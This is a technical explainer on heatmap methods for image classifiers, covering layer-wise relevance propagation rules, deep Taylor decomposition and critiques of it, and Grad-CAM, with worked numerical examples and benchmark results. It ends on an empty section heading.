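Pixels need rules of their own. The gamma and alpha-beta rules assume that inputs are never negative. That is true after a ReLU, but image values often run below zero once a program has normalized them. Samek, Arras and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, list three rules for such cases:

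- The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. Weights of 3 and −1 give shares of 90% and 10%.
- The zB rule, or box rule, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, l and h. It replaces the contribution xw with xw − lw⁺ − hw⁻, which is never negative.
- The flat rule gives every input the same share. It shows which area a neuron covers, without picking out features inside it.

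Under the box rule, a pixel with a value of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255 counts as 200 if its weight is 1. If its weight is −1, it counts as 55, because it lies 55 below the value that would have suppressed the neuron most. A black pixel with a weight of −1 counts as 255. Under LRP-0, a pixel with a value of zero always gets zero relevance, even if its darkness affected the network's score, so the heatmap depends on which shade is coded as zero.

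The box and w² rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, a later attempt to derive the rules mathematically.

### Pooling, biases, normalization and shortcuts

Networks contain other operations besides weighted sums and ReLUs, and each needs some treatment.

Max pooling sends all the relevance to the largest value in the window, as backpropagation does with the gradient. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply. If an average-pooling window holds the values 3 and 1 and its output has a relevance of 8, LRP-0 assigns them 6 and 2.

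A positive bias absorbs part of the relevance. If two inputs contribute 2 and 1 and the bias adds 1, the total is 4. A relevance of 4 then gives the inputs 2 and 1, and the remaining 1 stays with the bias. A negative bias adds relevance instead. With a bias of −1 and a relevance of 2, the inputs still receive 2 and 1, which is 1 more than the neuron had. These gains and losses build up over many layers, so a heatmap's sum can differ from the class score even under LRP-0. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. That restores the sum, but it assigns pixels a part of the score that didn't come from any pixel.

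After training, batch normalization rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts. Samek and colleagues merge it into the neighbouring layer before running LRP. If a layer computes 2x + 1 and the normalization multiplies by 3 and subtracts 1, a single layer that computes 6x + 2 can replace both. The merged network gives the same outputs, and LRP is then applied to just one weighted sum.

Residual networks such as ResNet-50 use skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. This addition is a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1, so the general formula covers it. If the shortcut carried 3 and the block 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 for the shortcut and 2 for the block. If they carried 3 and −2, LRP-0 assigns 24 to the shortcut and −16 to the block, while the z-plus rule gives the shortcut all 8. Both rules conserve the total, so conservation again does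 not determine how much the block mattered.

### What the 2015 paper demonstrated

Bach and colleagues tested their approach on two kinds of classifier. The first was the bag-of-words model, an older design that counts how often certain small patterns occur in an image and passes the counts to a separate classifier. One such model was trained to distinguish image tiles with polygons from tiles without them. For this model they used a Taylor approximation in the top layer and LRP below it. The heatmaps were positive around polygons, weakly negative around circles and close to zero elsewhere, although the training labels did not include the locations of the shapes.

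Other bag-of-words models had learned to recognize objects in photographs from the Pascal VOC 2009 contest. Their heatmaps for "person" highlighted faces and hands. Blue sky seemed to raise the score for "airplane", while the plane's tail consistently lowered it. The maps for "cat" highlighted fur, but also wood and plaster with a similar texture. These findings are more useful than an outline of the cat because they suggest how the classifier might go wrong.

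Bach and colleagues also trained several neural networks on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The best had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons and got 99.2% of the digits right. They coded black pixels as 1 and white pixels as −1, so that blank areas could receive relevance. In pictures of a 4, the gap at the top counted as evidence for "4" and against "9", which would have a stroke there.

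They also tested the maps by inverting the pixels of a digit in order of relevance, highest first. The score for the correct class fell quickly, whereas inverting pixels with relevances near zero lowered it much more slowly. In some cases the network came to classify a 3 as an 8. This shows that the maps contained information about what the network used. But they computed these maps with LRP-0 on a ReLU network, so by the proof above the results support gradient times input equally well.

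In the last experiment, Bach and colleagues applied the epsilon rule, with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, and the alpha-beta rule, with α = 2 and β = 1, to a ready-made ImageNet network from the Caffe software package. The maps highlighted a rooster's comb, the red spots on a black widow spider, and the rim and handle of an espresso cup. For a tabby cat, they highlighted its fur and also the road beneath it, which had a similar colour and texture. Strongly patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance, so the maps did more than trace edges. On two pictures of toilet paper, the method picked out nothing distinctive, which Bach and colleagues attributed to the network's low scores for that class.

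A larger ε made the maps coarser and removed most of the negative relevance. The researchers suggested that much of the negative relevance comes from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, which ε damps most. They described this as a qualitative argument, checked on a small number of images. The ImageNet results are also qualitative. They consist of a few plausible-looking maps, without a count of how often the maps were right. The open questions the researchers listed included whether dividing relevance in proportion to contributions has any analytical justification, and how to measure the quality of a heatmap.

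### Different rules at different depths

In 2015, Bach and colleagues presented single rules for a whole network. Current practice combines several, and Samek and colleagues warn that the epsilon rule alone can give poor results for an image classifier. Their recipe for a typical convolutional network goes from top to bottom:

- Near the output, in the fully connected layers and perhaps the last convolutional ones, use the epsilon rule. LRP-0 is suitable only for very simple functions, such as the top few layers.
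- In the lower convolutional layers, use the gamma or alpha-beta rule.
- At the pixels, use the box or w² rule, or the flat rule for a coarser map.

The reason is that the gradient in deep networks changes erratically between almost identical inputs, a problem called gradient shattering. LRP-0 follows the gradient, so its results are noisy too. Near the output, the gradient has passed through few layers, so the problem is mild and negative evidence is worth keeping. Samek and colleagues argue that closer to the input, it becomes hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt. They find it more practical to assign relevance to a group of pixels, and favoring positive contributions has that effect.

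The last row of the table for the worked example follows this pattern. With LRP-0 at the output, h₂ keeps its relevance of −1. The z-plus rule then passes all of that to x₁, the only input that contributed positively to h₂. This −1 cancels the 1 that x₁ receives from h₁, leaving 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The score for x₁ happens to match the effect of removing it, but removing x₂ lowers the output by 3, not 2, so the match for x₁ doesn't mean much.

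For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with the z-plus rule in every hidden layer, since it has no settings to tune. This seems to conflict with their own criterion that features contradicting the decision should receive negative relevance, because the z-plus rule produces only positive relevance when the score is positive. Bach and colleagues had rejected a simple linear rule of their own for the same reason. The positive-only rules also tend to give nearly the same map for every class, which is a more serious fault.

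The recipe is based on some experience, but it gives the user a lot of freedom. Samek and colleagues recommend searching for the best combination of rules if there is an objective way to score the results. Without one, the obvious way to choose is by eye, which favors maps that look right to a person, whether or not they are faithful to the network.

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues used a combination of this kind on microscope images of skin, breast and lung tissue. They trained a GoogLeNet to detect tumours, then applied the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to its fully connected layer and the z-plus rule to its convolutional layers. High relevance fell mainly on cell nuclei and the material around them. The relevance maps separated cancer cells marked by a pathologist from other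 cells better than random maps did. This comparison assumes that a good network uses all the cancer cells in view.

### The authors' case and recent uses

In later overviews, LRP's developers stress its practicality. Montavon and colleagues say it scales to very complex networks through purpose-built rules. Samek and colleagues add that an explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, so a graphics processor can produce hundreds per second. Methods that cover parts of the image and run the network again, such as the grey square of Zeiler and Fergus, are much slower. However, using LRP requires knowing the network's structure and choosing a suitable rule for each type of layer.

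They also list three properties that a faithful explanation should have. Relevances should add up roughly to the score, depend on both the input and how the model uses it, and have meaningful signs. For a linear model, the bare gradient has none of these properties, while multiplying each input by its weight, which is again gradient times input, gives an explanation with all three. The properties are therefore a reason to prefer LRP to the bare gradient, but not to gradient times input.

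For that comparison, Samek and colleagues used a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres. They applied LRP with the z-plus rule on the image side and mainly the epsilon rule for the words of the question. They then counted how often each word was among the three most relevant in a question. For questions about whether two objects had the same shape, LRP ranked "shape" in the top three 5,534 times, compared with 3,001 times for a method that removes one word at a time. For gradient times input, the most frequent words were "object", "the" and "thing".

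The images were more informative. Samek and colleagues picked three questions about colour for which the network had given a wrong answer with high confidence. In each case, LRP's map was strongest on an object of the colour in that answer. For a question about a green cube, for example, the network's output was "blue", and the map highlighted a blue cube nearby. The maps from gradient times input were less distinct and put some relevance on the empty background. A map that explains a mistake is better evidence than one that outlines the right object, because it can't seem plausible just by matching the correct answer. But three images are very few, and Samek and colleagues didn't paint over the blue cube to see whether the answer changed.

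Zennit, a library for the PyTorch framework, provides ready-made combinations of rules. Their names, such as EpsilonGammaBox and EpsilonPlusFlat, list the rules in order from the output down to the pixels. The library's tutorial covers both VGG and ResNet models.

Some recent work applies LRP outside photography. Razzaq and Zhao (2025), in *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, adapted it to a network that uses vibrations to predict how long a machine's bearings will last. Higgs and colleagues describe a network by Hoffman and others (2025) that forecasts the movement of Arctic sea ice. The LRP explanations of its forecasts use the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule elsewhere, and they highlight known drivers such as the wind.

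Higgs and colleagues also measured how far the rules depart from gradient times input, on a small ReLU network that predicts a simulated chaotic system with three variables. The correlation with gradient times input was 0.95 both with the epsilon rule in every layer and with the gamma rule in the second-to-last layer. With the z-plus rule in that layer, it dropped to 0.68. They advise against rules that favour positive contributions where opposing effects matter, as in weather and climate, unless the aim is to find what drives an extreme event such as a heatwave.

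## Deep Taylor decomposition: can the redistribution rules be derived? 2015 to 2022

Bach and colleagues left open whether there is an analytical reason for dividing relevance in proportion to contributions. Several of them helped look for one in December 2015. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derived propagation rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard tool of calculus. If the derivation held, users would no longer have to choose a rule by trial and error.

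### Expanding a score around a root

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at one point from its value and slope at another. At 3, the function x² has the value 9 and the slope 6, so the estimate at 3.1 is 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6. The true value is 9.61. For the class score f of an image x, expanded around a reference image x̃, the estimate is

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ gₚ(xₚ − x̃ₚ)

where gₚ is the gradient with respect to pixel p at the reference image. If the score of the reference image is zero, the image is called a root point, and the estimate consists only of one term per pixel. These terms can serve as the pixels' relevances.

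A good root resembles the original image but lacks the object. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building and the same photograph with the building blurred. The sky is identical in both, so its pixels receive no relevance.

This is hard to do for a whole network. Finding the nearest root takes many runs of the network, and the search can fail. The estimate also leaves out any part of the score that depends on several pixels jointly. In a test on a small network, maps based on the nearest root did not account for a large fraction of the score.

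Deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately instead. When a ReLU neuron is active, its output is a weighted sum plus a bias, so a first-order expansion has no error and finding a root takes one line of algebra.

Montavon and colleagues call a heatmap consistent if it satisfies conservation and contains no negative values. Even a map that assigns all the relevance to the first pixel is consistent. The ban on negative values is also a strong assumption, because it means that nothing in the image counts against the class. Bach and colleagues had found evidence against the class in some of their own maps.

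### From a search direction to a rule

Suppose a neuron has inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ, bias b and a positive output R that equals its relevance. The derivation starts at the actual input and moves in some direction v until the output reaches zero.

1. The points along the way are x − tv, where t is the distance moved in units of v.
2. The output is zero where Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tvᵢ) + b = 0. Since Σ wᵢxᵢ + b is R, this happens at t = R / Σ wᵢvᵢ.
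3. The slope with respect to input i is wᵢ, so its term in the expansion is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = wᵢvᵢt.
4. Putting in t gives Rᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ / Σ vᵢwᵢ) R.

The last line is a propagation rule for any direction v whose weighted sum Σ vᵢwᵢ isn't zero, and the shares always add up to R.

A neuron with weights 2 and −1, inputs 2 and 1, and no bias has an output of 4 − 1 = 3. The w² rule moves in the direction of the weights, (2, −1), which leads to the nearest root. There, Σ vᵢwᵢ is 4 + 1 = 5, so t is 0.6 and the root is (0.8, 1.6). The first input is 1.2 above its value at the root and has a weight of 2, so it receives 2.4. The second is 0.6 below its value at the root and has a weight of −1, so it receives 0.6. Other directions give other rules:

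| Rule | Direction | Root | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | The weights: (2, −1) | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| LRP-0, or z rule | The inputs: (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| Z-plus | Only inputs with positive weights: (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | The inputs, with x₁ doubled: (4, 1) | (0.29, 0.57) | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| Box, for inputs from 0 to 3 | Away from the least favourable values: (2, −2) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

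The rules assign different relevance to x₂ because they compare its value of 1 with different reference values. Its weight is negative, so increasing x₂ lowers the output. LRP-0 compares it with 0 and assigns it −1, while the box rule compares it with 2 and assigns it 1. The z-plus rule leaves x₂ unchanged, so it assigns it 0.

All five rows pass the arithmetic check, as would any other pair of numbers that adds up to 3. For example, the root (5.5, 11) gives x₁ a relevance of −7 and x₂ a relevance of 10, and the output there is 2 × 5.5 − 11 = 0, as required. Since every such pair has a root that produces it, choosing one root requires a further reason.

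### What narrows the choice

Montavon and colleagues choose a root mainly by the range of values the inputs can take. If any value is possible, they choose the nearest root, which gives the w² rule. After a ReLU, inputs can't be negative, so the nearest root may be impossible. For example, a neuron with weights 1 and 1 and inputs 3 and 0 has its nearest root at (1.5, −1.5), where the second input is negative. They therefore use the z-plus rule for hidden layers and the box rule for pixels, whose values have both a lower and an upper limit.

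The z-plus rule always has a root in the permitted range if the bias is zero or negative. Setting every input with a positive weight to zero leaves only terms that can't be positive, so the output must reach zero somewhere along the way. The path towards the origin used by LRP-0 also stays within the range and contains a root. The reason to prefer z-plus over LRP-0 is therefore the ban on negative relevance, not the range of the inputs.

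The z-plus rule also doesn't necessarily pick the nearest permitted root. In the table, the w² root at (0.8, 1.6) contains no negative values and lies 1.34 from the input, while the z-plus root lies 1.5 away. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for restricted inputs don't search for the nearest root. They chose paths on which a root is easy to find.

A positive bias can leave a neuron with no permitted root. For example, if a neuron has a weight of 1, a bias of 1 and an input that can't be negative, its output never falls below 1. Montavon and colleagues kept all biases at or below zero in the networks they trained. In ready-made networks, they treated each positive bias as an additional neuron that could receive relevance, which the derivation doesn't cover.

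The network used to test the rules had 400 hidden neurons and took pictures of two handwritten digits side by side as input. It was trained to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Its output was the sum of its hidden activations, so each hidden neuron's relevance equalled its activation, as the derivation requires. The relevances in the w² and box-rule maps added up to the output, and most of the relevance fell on the correct digit. The formula guarantees that the sums match, so the match confirms that the software worked but doesn't support one root over another.

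### Deep networks and the constant factor

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it, so the derivation doesn't apply directly. Montavon and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict the relevance from the activations below. Doing this for every neuron in a large network would be impractical, so they also proposed an approximation that needs no training.

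Suppose the z-plus rule has already distributed relevance to a hidden layer. The relevance of neuron k is then its activation aₖ multiplied by a factor cₖ:

Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₗ⁺

Here l runs over the neurons above and j over all the neurons in the same layer as k. The approximation treats cₖ as a constant, so a neuron's relevance is a scaled copy of its activation and has the same roots. When the rule divides the relevance into shares, cₖ cancels. The one-neuron rules therefore work unchanged in every layer, and a single backward pass computes the relevances without any search for roots.

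But the formula for cₖ contains the activations of the other neurons and the relevances in the layer above, which change with the image. Montavon and colleagues argue that cₖ depends on them only weakly.

The factor relating a neuron's relevance to its activation can vary substantially in the two-input network used earlier to compare the LRP rules. That network has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and its output is h₁ − h₂. For inputs of 1 and 2, h₁ has an activation of 3 and a z-plus relevance of 2, so its factor is 0.67. Lowering x₁ to 0.5 reduces the activation to 2.5. If the factor were constant, the relevance would fall to 1.67. Instead, h₂ drops to zero, so the relevance rises to 2.5 and the factor rises to 1.

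We can't tell from one small network how large the error usually is. Montavon and colleagues offer some evidence from a deeper version of their digit network, where the approximation's maps looked about as good as the trained model's. But this isn't an independent check, because both rely on the assumption that the influence of the higher layers is nearly constant with respect to the neurons below.

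They also applied the approximation to two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, using the box rule for the pixels and the z-plus rule everywhere else. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and a motorbike's wheels, and largely ignored the grass behind the motorbike. When sheep stood against a background of the same colour, much of the relevance went to the background. They compared the maps by eye on a handful of images and did not alter the highlighted parts to see whether the score fell.

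Montavon and colleagues' supplement compares the new maps with those from the older LRP rules. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave maps that were too sparse on GoogLeNet and contained much negative relevance on digits. The deep Taylor maps looked similar in all settings, which helped anyone who didn't want to tune a rule. However, the older rules gave sharper maps and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The derived rules therefore weren't clearly better in this comparison, and the supplement left the reason for the older rules' advantages to future work.

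### Roots in the wrong region

In a doctoral thesis that compiles several earlier publications, Sixt (2024) concludes that deep Taylor decomposition either fails to determine an explanation or reduces to gradient times input. The argument concerns where the roots may lie.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same neurons stay active, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and its gradient doesn't change. The inputs for which this holds form a linear region. When a neuron switches on or off, the input enters another region, with a different weighted sum. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input, or on its edge. Applying the expansion one layer at a time doesn't relax this condition, because the relevance in a hidden layer depends on every neuron above it.

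The propagation rules don't enforce the condition. In the two-input network, the w² rule places the root for h₁ at (−0.5, 0.5). Moving there from (1, 2) switches off h₂, so the root lies in another region, where the output has a different gradient.

A point with zero output isn't necessarily a valid root either. A neuron with a weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an input of 3 outputs 2. At an input of 0, both its output and its slope are zero, so an expansion around 0 would estimate the output at 3 as 0. The correct root is 1, where the neuron switches on. This undermines Montavon and colleagues' claim that a negative bias makes the origin a usable root, although their formulas avoid the error for a single neuron because they stop at the first root on the path.

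If all the roots lie in the right region, the result depends on whether they move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed, the relevance of a hidden neuron is a slope multiplied by the difference between its activation and a constant. The constant disappears when the next expansion takes a gradient, so the ordinary gradients multiply layer by layer, as in backpropagation. At the pixels, the relevance is the gradient of the class score multiplied by the difference between the image and the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input.

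The two-input network shows the effect of treating the factor as constant. Under the z-plus rule, h₁ holds all the relevance, which near the input (1, 2) equals h₁ − h₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂. Expanding this expression around the origin gives −1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, the same as gradient times input. The z-plus rule gives 0.67 and 1.33 only because it approximates the factor as constant, not because it uses a Taylor expansion.

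Roots that move with the input allow almost any result. At the output of the same network, every point where h₁ and h₂ are equal is a root. If their common value there is r, h₁ receives 3 − r and h₂ receives r − 1. The theory does not prevent r from changing with x₁ at some rate k. The slopes of h₁'s and h₂'s relevance with respect to x₁ then become 1 − k and k − 2, and these slopes determine what x₁ receives in the next step. If the expansions for h₁ and h₂ use different roots, a suitable k can give x₁ any relevance. This problem is more serious than the freedom to choose one neuron's root, because it remains even when every root is in the correct region.

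### The test on a random network

Sixt also tested whether the roots used by common rules lie in the same linear region as the input. The test network had ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons, with random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, Sixt computed the roots explicitly and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. The gradients must be equal if the two points share a region.

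With the gamma rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.70% of the roots. LRP-0, the w² rule and the z-plus rule also fell short of the 100% that the theory requires. Equal gradients don't prove that two points share a region, so the true figures may be lower. For the gamma rule, 13.85% of the roots left the network's output unchanged, and a comparison with such a point can't account for the output. Some of these cases may be trivial, because a neuron that was already off has the input itself as its root.

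The network was tiny and untrained, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that these rules always choose valid roots. The experiment didn't measure how often the roots fail in a trained image classifier. The failure rate is expected to be higher there, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. The experiment also didn't measure how far the relevances were from those that valid roots would give. A root just across a boundary where the gradient barely changes would count as a failure, even though it would have little effect on the relevances.

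The method's developers had already stopped relying on the derivation to choose rules. They recommend different rules at different depths for practical reasons, and the 2019 overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* advises asking people which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand. A 2022 chapter by Samek and colleagues still describes LRP as a series of local Taylor expansions. That description is accurate for a single neuron, but it doesn't justify the complete map.

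### Choosing the direction from data

A second objection applies even to a linear model, in which every expansion is exact and all inputs share one region. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) observe in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* that data usually contain a signal, which the model is trained to recover, and distractors, which vary for unrelated reasons. The model's weights must both respond to the signal and cancel the distractors, so an input that contains no signal may still have a large weight.

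The problem appears even with two pixels, where x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. With a signal of 2 and noise of 3, the pixels are 5 and 3 and the output is 2. LRP-0 assigns the pixels relevances of 5 and −3, and the w² rule assigns 1 and 1, so both rules give relevance to x₂ although it contains no signal. If the noise rises to 4, the output stays at 2, but the LRP-0 relevances change to 6 and −4.

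The z-plus rule assigns 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, which looks right but depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose x₂ is 5 minus the noise, and the model computes x₁ + x₂ − 5. The pixels are then 5 and 2, and the output is still 2. The z-plus rule now assigns 1.43 to x₁ and 0.57 to x₂, even though x₂ still contains only noise.

Kindermans and colleagues read each rule as an assumption about the data. Using LRP-0 amounts to assuming that the input is signal without noise, and using the w² rule amounts to assuming that the signal varies in the direction of the weights. They argue that a root should differ from the input only in its signal, and that the direction of the search for it should come from the data rather than from the range of values an input can take.

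To learn this direction, they run many examples through the network and use regression to find how strongly each input of a neuron varies with the neuron's output before the ReLU. In the two-pixel example, x₁ rises by 1 when the signal rises by 1, while x₂ doesn't change on average, so the direction is (1, 0). Moving from (5, 3) along this direction leads to the root (3, 3), which keeps the noise and removes only the signal, so the relevances are 2 and 0. A variant called the a⁺ rule limits the direction to inputs that are active in the given image, since the learned proportions would otherwise be the same for every image.

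Whether x₂ should receive relevance depends on what the heatmap is meant to show. If it is meant to show which pixels the network uses, it should include x₂. This pixel would count as important in an intervention check, because setting it to 0 raises the output from 2 to 5. The learned direction instead shows where the signal is in the data. Kindermans and colleagues accept that for a network with only ReLUs and max pooling, LRP-0 correctly decomposes the function that the network computes, but they object to reading the result as a map of the informative pixels.

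Kindermans and colleagues tried the rules on a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 to pixels between 0 and 1. The LRP-0 maps were crisp without noise, partly because the black background had a value of zero, and became worse as the noise increased. The a⁺ maps were much more stable. They concentrated on the centre of the image, where digits differ most, but gave more weight to the black areas beside a digit than to the digit itself. The researchers judged these preliminary results by eye, and they call for tests in which the relevant part of the image is known in advance.

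Kindermans and others later developed the learned directions into a method called PatternAttribution. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that its heatmaps do not depend on the parameters of the network's later layers, a fault that deep Taylor decomposition shares.

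## Grad-CAM: weighting feature maps by gradients, 2016

Researchers have to rebuild and retrain most classifiers before they can use class activation mapping on them. The method does not work at all on networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them, because those networks need more layers between the feature maps and the output.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, October 2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping. CAM takes the weight of each feature map from the network's last layer. Grad-CAM estimates that weight from gradients instead, so it works on a trained network without rebuilding it. It requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

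### From gradient to heatmap

1. Run the image through the network, then choose a class c and a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Call its feature maps fₖ, each with N cells.
2. Backpropagate from the class score S_c to that layer. Every cell of every map now has a gradient, ∂S_c/∂fₖ(x, y).
3. Average the gradients within each map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂S_c/∂fₖ(x, y).
4. At each cell, add up the activations of all the maps, each multiplied by its map's weight: Σ αₖfₖ(x, y).
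5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to object parts but still have positions, which the fully connected layers discard. In VGG-16 this layer gives a grid of 14 × 14 cells. The earlier the layer they used, the less accurately the map located the object.

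### The proof for networks with a pooling layer

On a network that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant factor, apart from the ReLU. The class score of such a network is S_c = Σ wₖFₖ, where Fₖ is the average of map k over its N cells. Raising one cell by a small amount changes the score by wₖ/N times that amount, so every cell in map k has the gradient wₖ/N. The average of these gradients, αₖ, is therefore also wₖ/N, and the weighted sum in step 4 is the class activation map divided by N. The paper's main text gives αₖ as equal to wₖ, but the proof in its appendix includes the factor 1/N, which disappears when a program rescales the map for display.

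The two feature maps from the earlier CAM example illustrate this. Map 1 has a 4 in its top-left cell, and map 2 has a 2 in each bottom cell. CAM weights them by 2 and −1 for class A, and by −1 and 1 for class B. Each map has four cells, so the Grad-CAM weights are a quarter of the CAM weights, or 0.5 and −0.25 for class A, and −0.25 and 0.25 for class B.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
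|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, before the ReLU | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Class A, after the ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Class B, before the ReLU | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B, after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before the ReLU, each row equals the class activation map divided by four and adds up to the class score. Class A's row also matches the relevance that LRP-0 assigns to these cells. After the ReLU, the rows add up to 2 and 1 while the scores are still 1 and 0, so the finished heatmap doesn't add up to the class score even in the one case where the weights are exact.

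### Other networks

With fully connected layers above the feature maps, the weights become approximations, partly because the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the same two feature maps feed two hidden neurons, ReLU(F₁ − 0.75) and ReLU(F₂), and the class score is their sum. The averages F₁ and F₂ are both 1, so the score is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Both neurons are active, so each map gets a weight of 0.25, and Grad-CAM assigns 1 to the top-left cell and 0.5 to each bottom cell. But setting the top-left activation to zero lowers the score by only 0.25, because the first neuron then switches off. Setting one bottom activation to zero lowers the score by 0.5, although Grad-CAM assigns that cell half the top-left cell's value.

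The averaging adds a second error. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every position, so gradients differ between the cells of a map. In VGG-16, max pooling follows the last convolutional layer, so normally at most one cell in four has a nonzero gradient. Grad-CAM still gives all 196 cells of a map the same weight, which can highlight places that didn't raise the score.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, compares Grad-CAM with a first-order Taylor approximation of the score, in which a cell's contribution is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its own gradient. The two agree in general only if the chosen layer comes directly before global average pooling. Cai still sees a reason to average the gradients, because individual gradients can be noisy or close to zero, while the activations preserve the layout of the image more dependably. Averaging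 may make the map steadier, but this is a practical argument, and users can't learn from it how large the error is for a particular network.

### The ReLU and the evidence it removes

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only what counts in favour of the class. They argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, calls the step a "visualization heuristic", and the derivation does not require it.

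The ReLU does improve the boxes that people draw from the maps. On ImageNet, leaving it out raised the top-1 localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%. A gap that large is odd, because the boxes enclose cells above 15% of the map's maximum, and a negative cell can't pass that threshold. Rescaling may explain it. If a program stretches class A's map of 2, 0, −0.5 and −0.5 to run from 0 to 1, the top-right cell rises from 0 to 0.2 and enters the box. In that case, the ReLU would help by setting the negative cells to 0 before the rescaling, which keeps the top-right cell at 0.

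Selvaraju and colleagues recover the discarded evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them, then continuing as before. For class A, this gives 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because it should mark regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. This holds in the small network with the pooling layer, where setting the bottom-left activation of map 2 to zero raises class A's score from 1 to 1.5. For real networks, they give an example using a photograph of a cat and a dog, but they don't remove either animal to see whether the score rises.

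### Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map can show that the cat mattered, but it is too coarse to show whether the ears or the stripes did. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. They called the result Guided Grad-CAM. For the class "tiger cat", it leaves out the dog and shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes sharply.

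Selvaraju and colleagues describe the stripes as important for predicting "tiger cat", but the Guided Grad-CAM image is weak evidence for that. Nie and colleagues later showed that guided backpropagation largely redraws the edges in the image whatever the class, and a striped cat has edges at its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM therefore gets its sensitivity to class from the coarse Grad-CAM map and most of its detail from the photograph. It would show stripes inside the highlighted area even if the network had recognized the cat by its outline.

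### Boxes and pointing

For the localization test, Selvaraju and colleagues used a ready-made VGG-16 and the ImageNet validation set. They drew bounding boxes as Zhou and colleagues had, but with a threshold of 15% of the map's maximum instead of 20%. They also compared Grad-CAM with c-MWP, which passes probabilities instead of gradients backward through the network.

| | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error | Top-1 classification error |
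|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, on a rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Grad-CAM has the lowest top-1 localization error, but it beats CAM only because the network rebuilt for CAM mislabels more pictures. Among the pictures with the right top label, the box was also right for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM therefore locates objects about as well as CAM and doesn't require retraining, which is a good enough reason to prefer it.

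The same benchmark can favor worse explanations. The error fell from 59.65% to 58.19% with absolute gradients, and to 59.14% with guided backpropagation's rule at the ReLUs. These errors are higher than those in the table because they come from one crop of each picture instead of ten. Yet the maps with absolute gradients looked somewhat worse, and those with the guided rule distinguished less well between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class, so a map can score well without distinguishing between classes.

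Their other localization test was the pointing game, which normally checks whether the brightest point of a map lies on the named object. That version covers only objects that are in the picture, so they made maps for a network's top five predictions and rejected any prediction whose map had a maximum below a threshold. Rejecting a class absent from the picture counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30% on a GoogLeNet trained further on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each.

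### What people made of the maps

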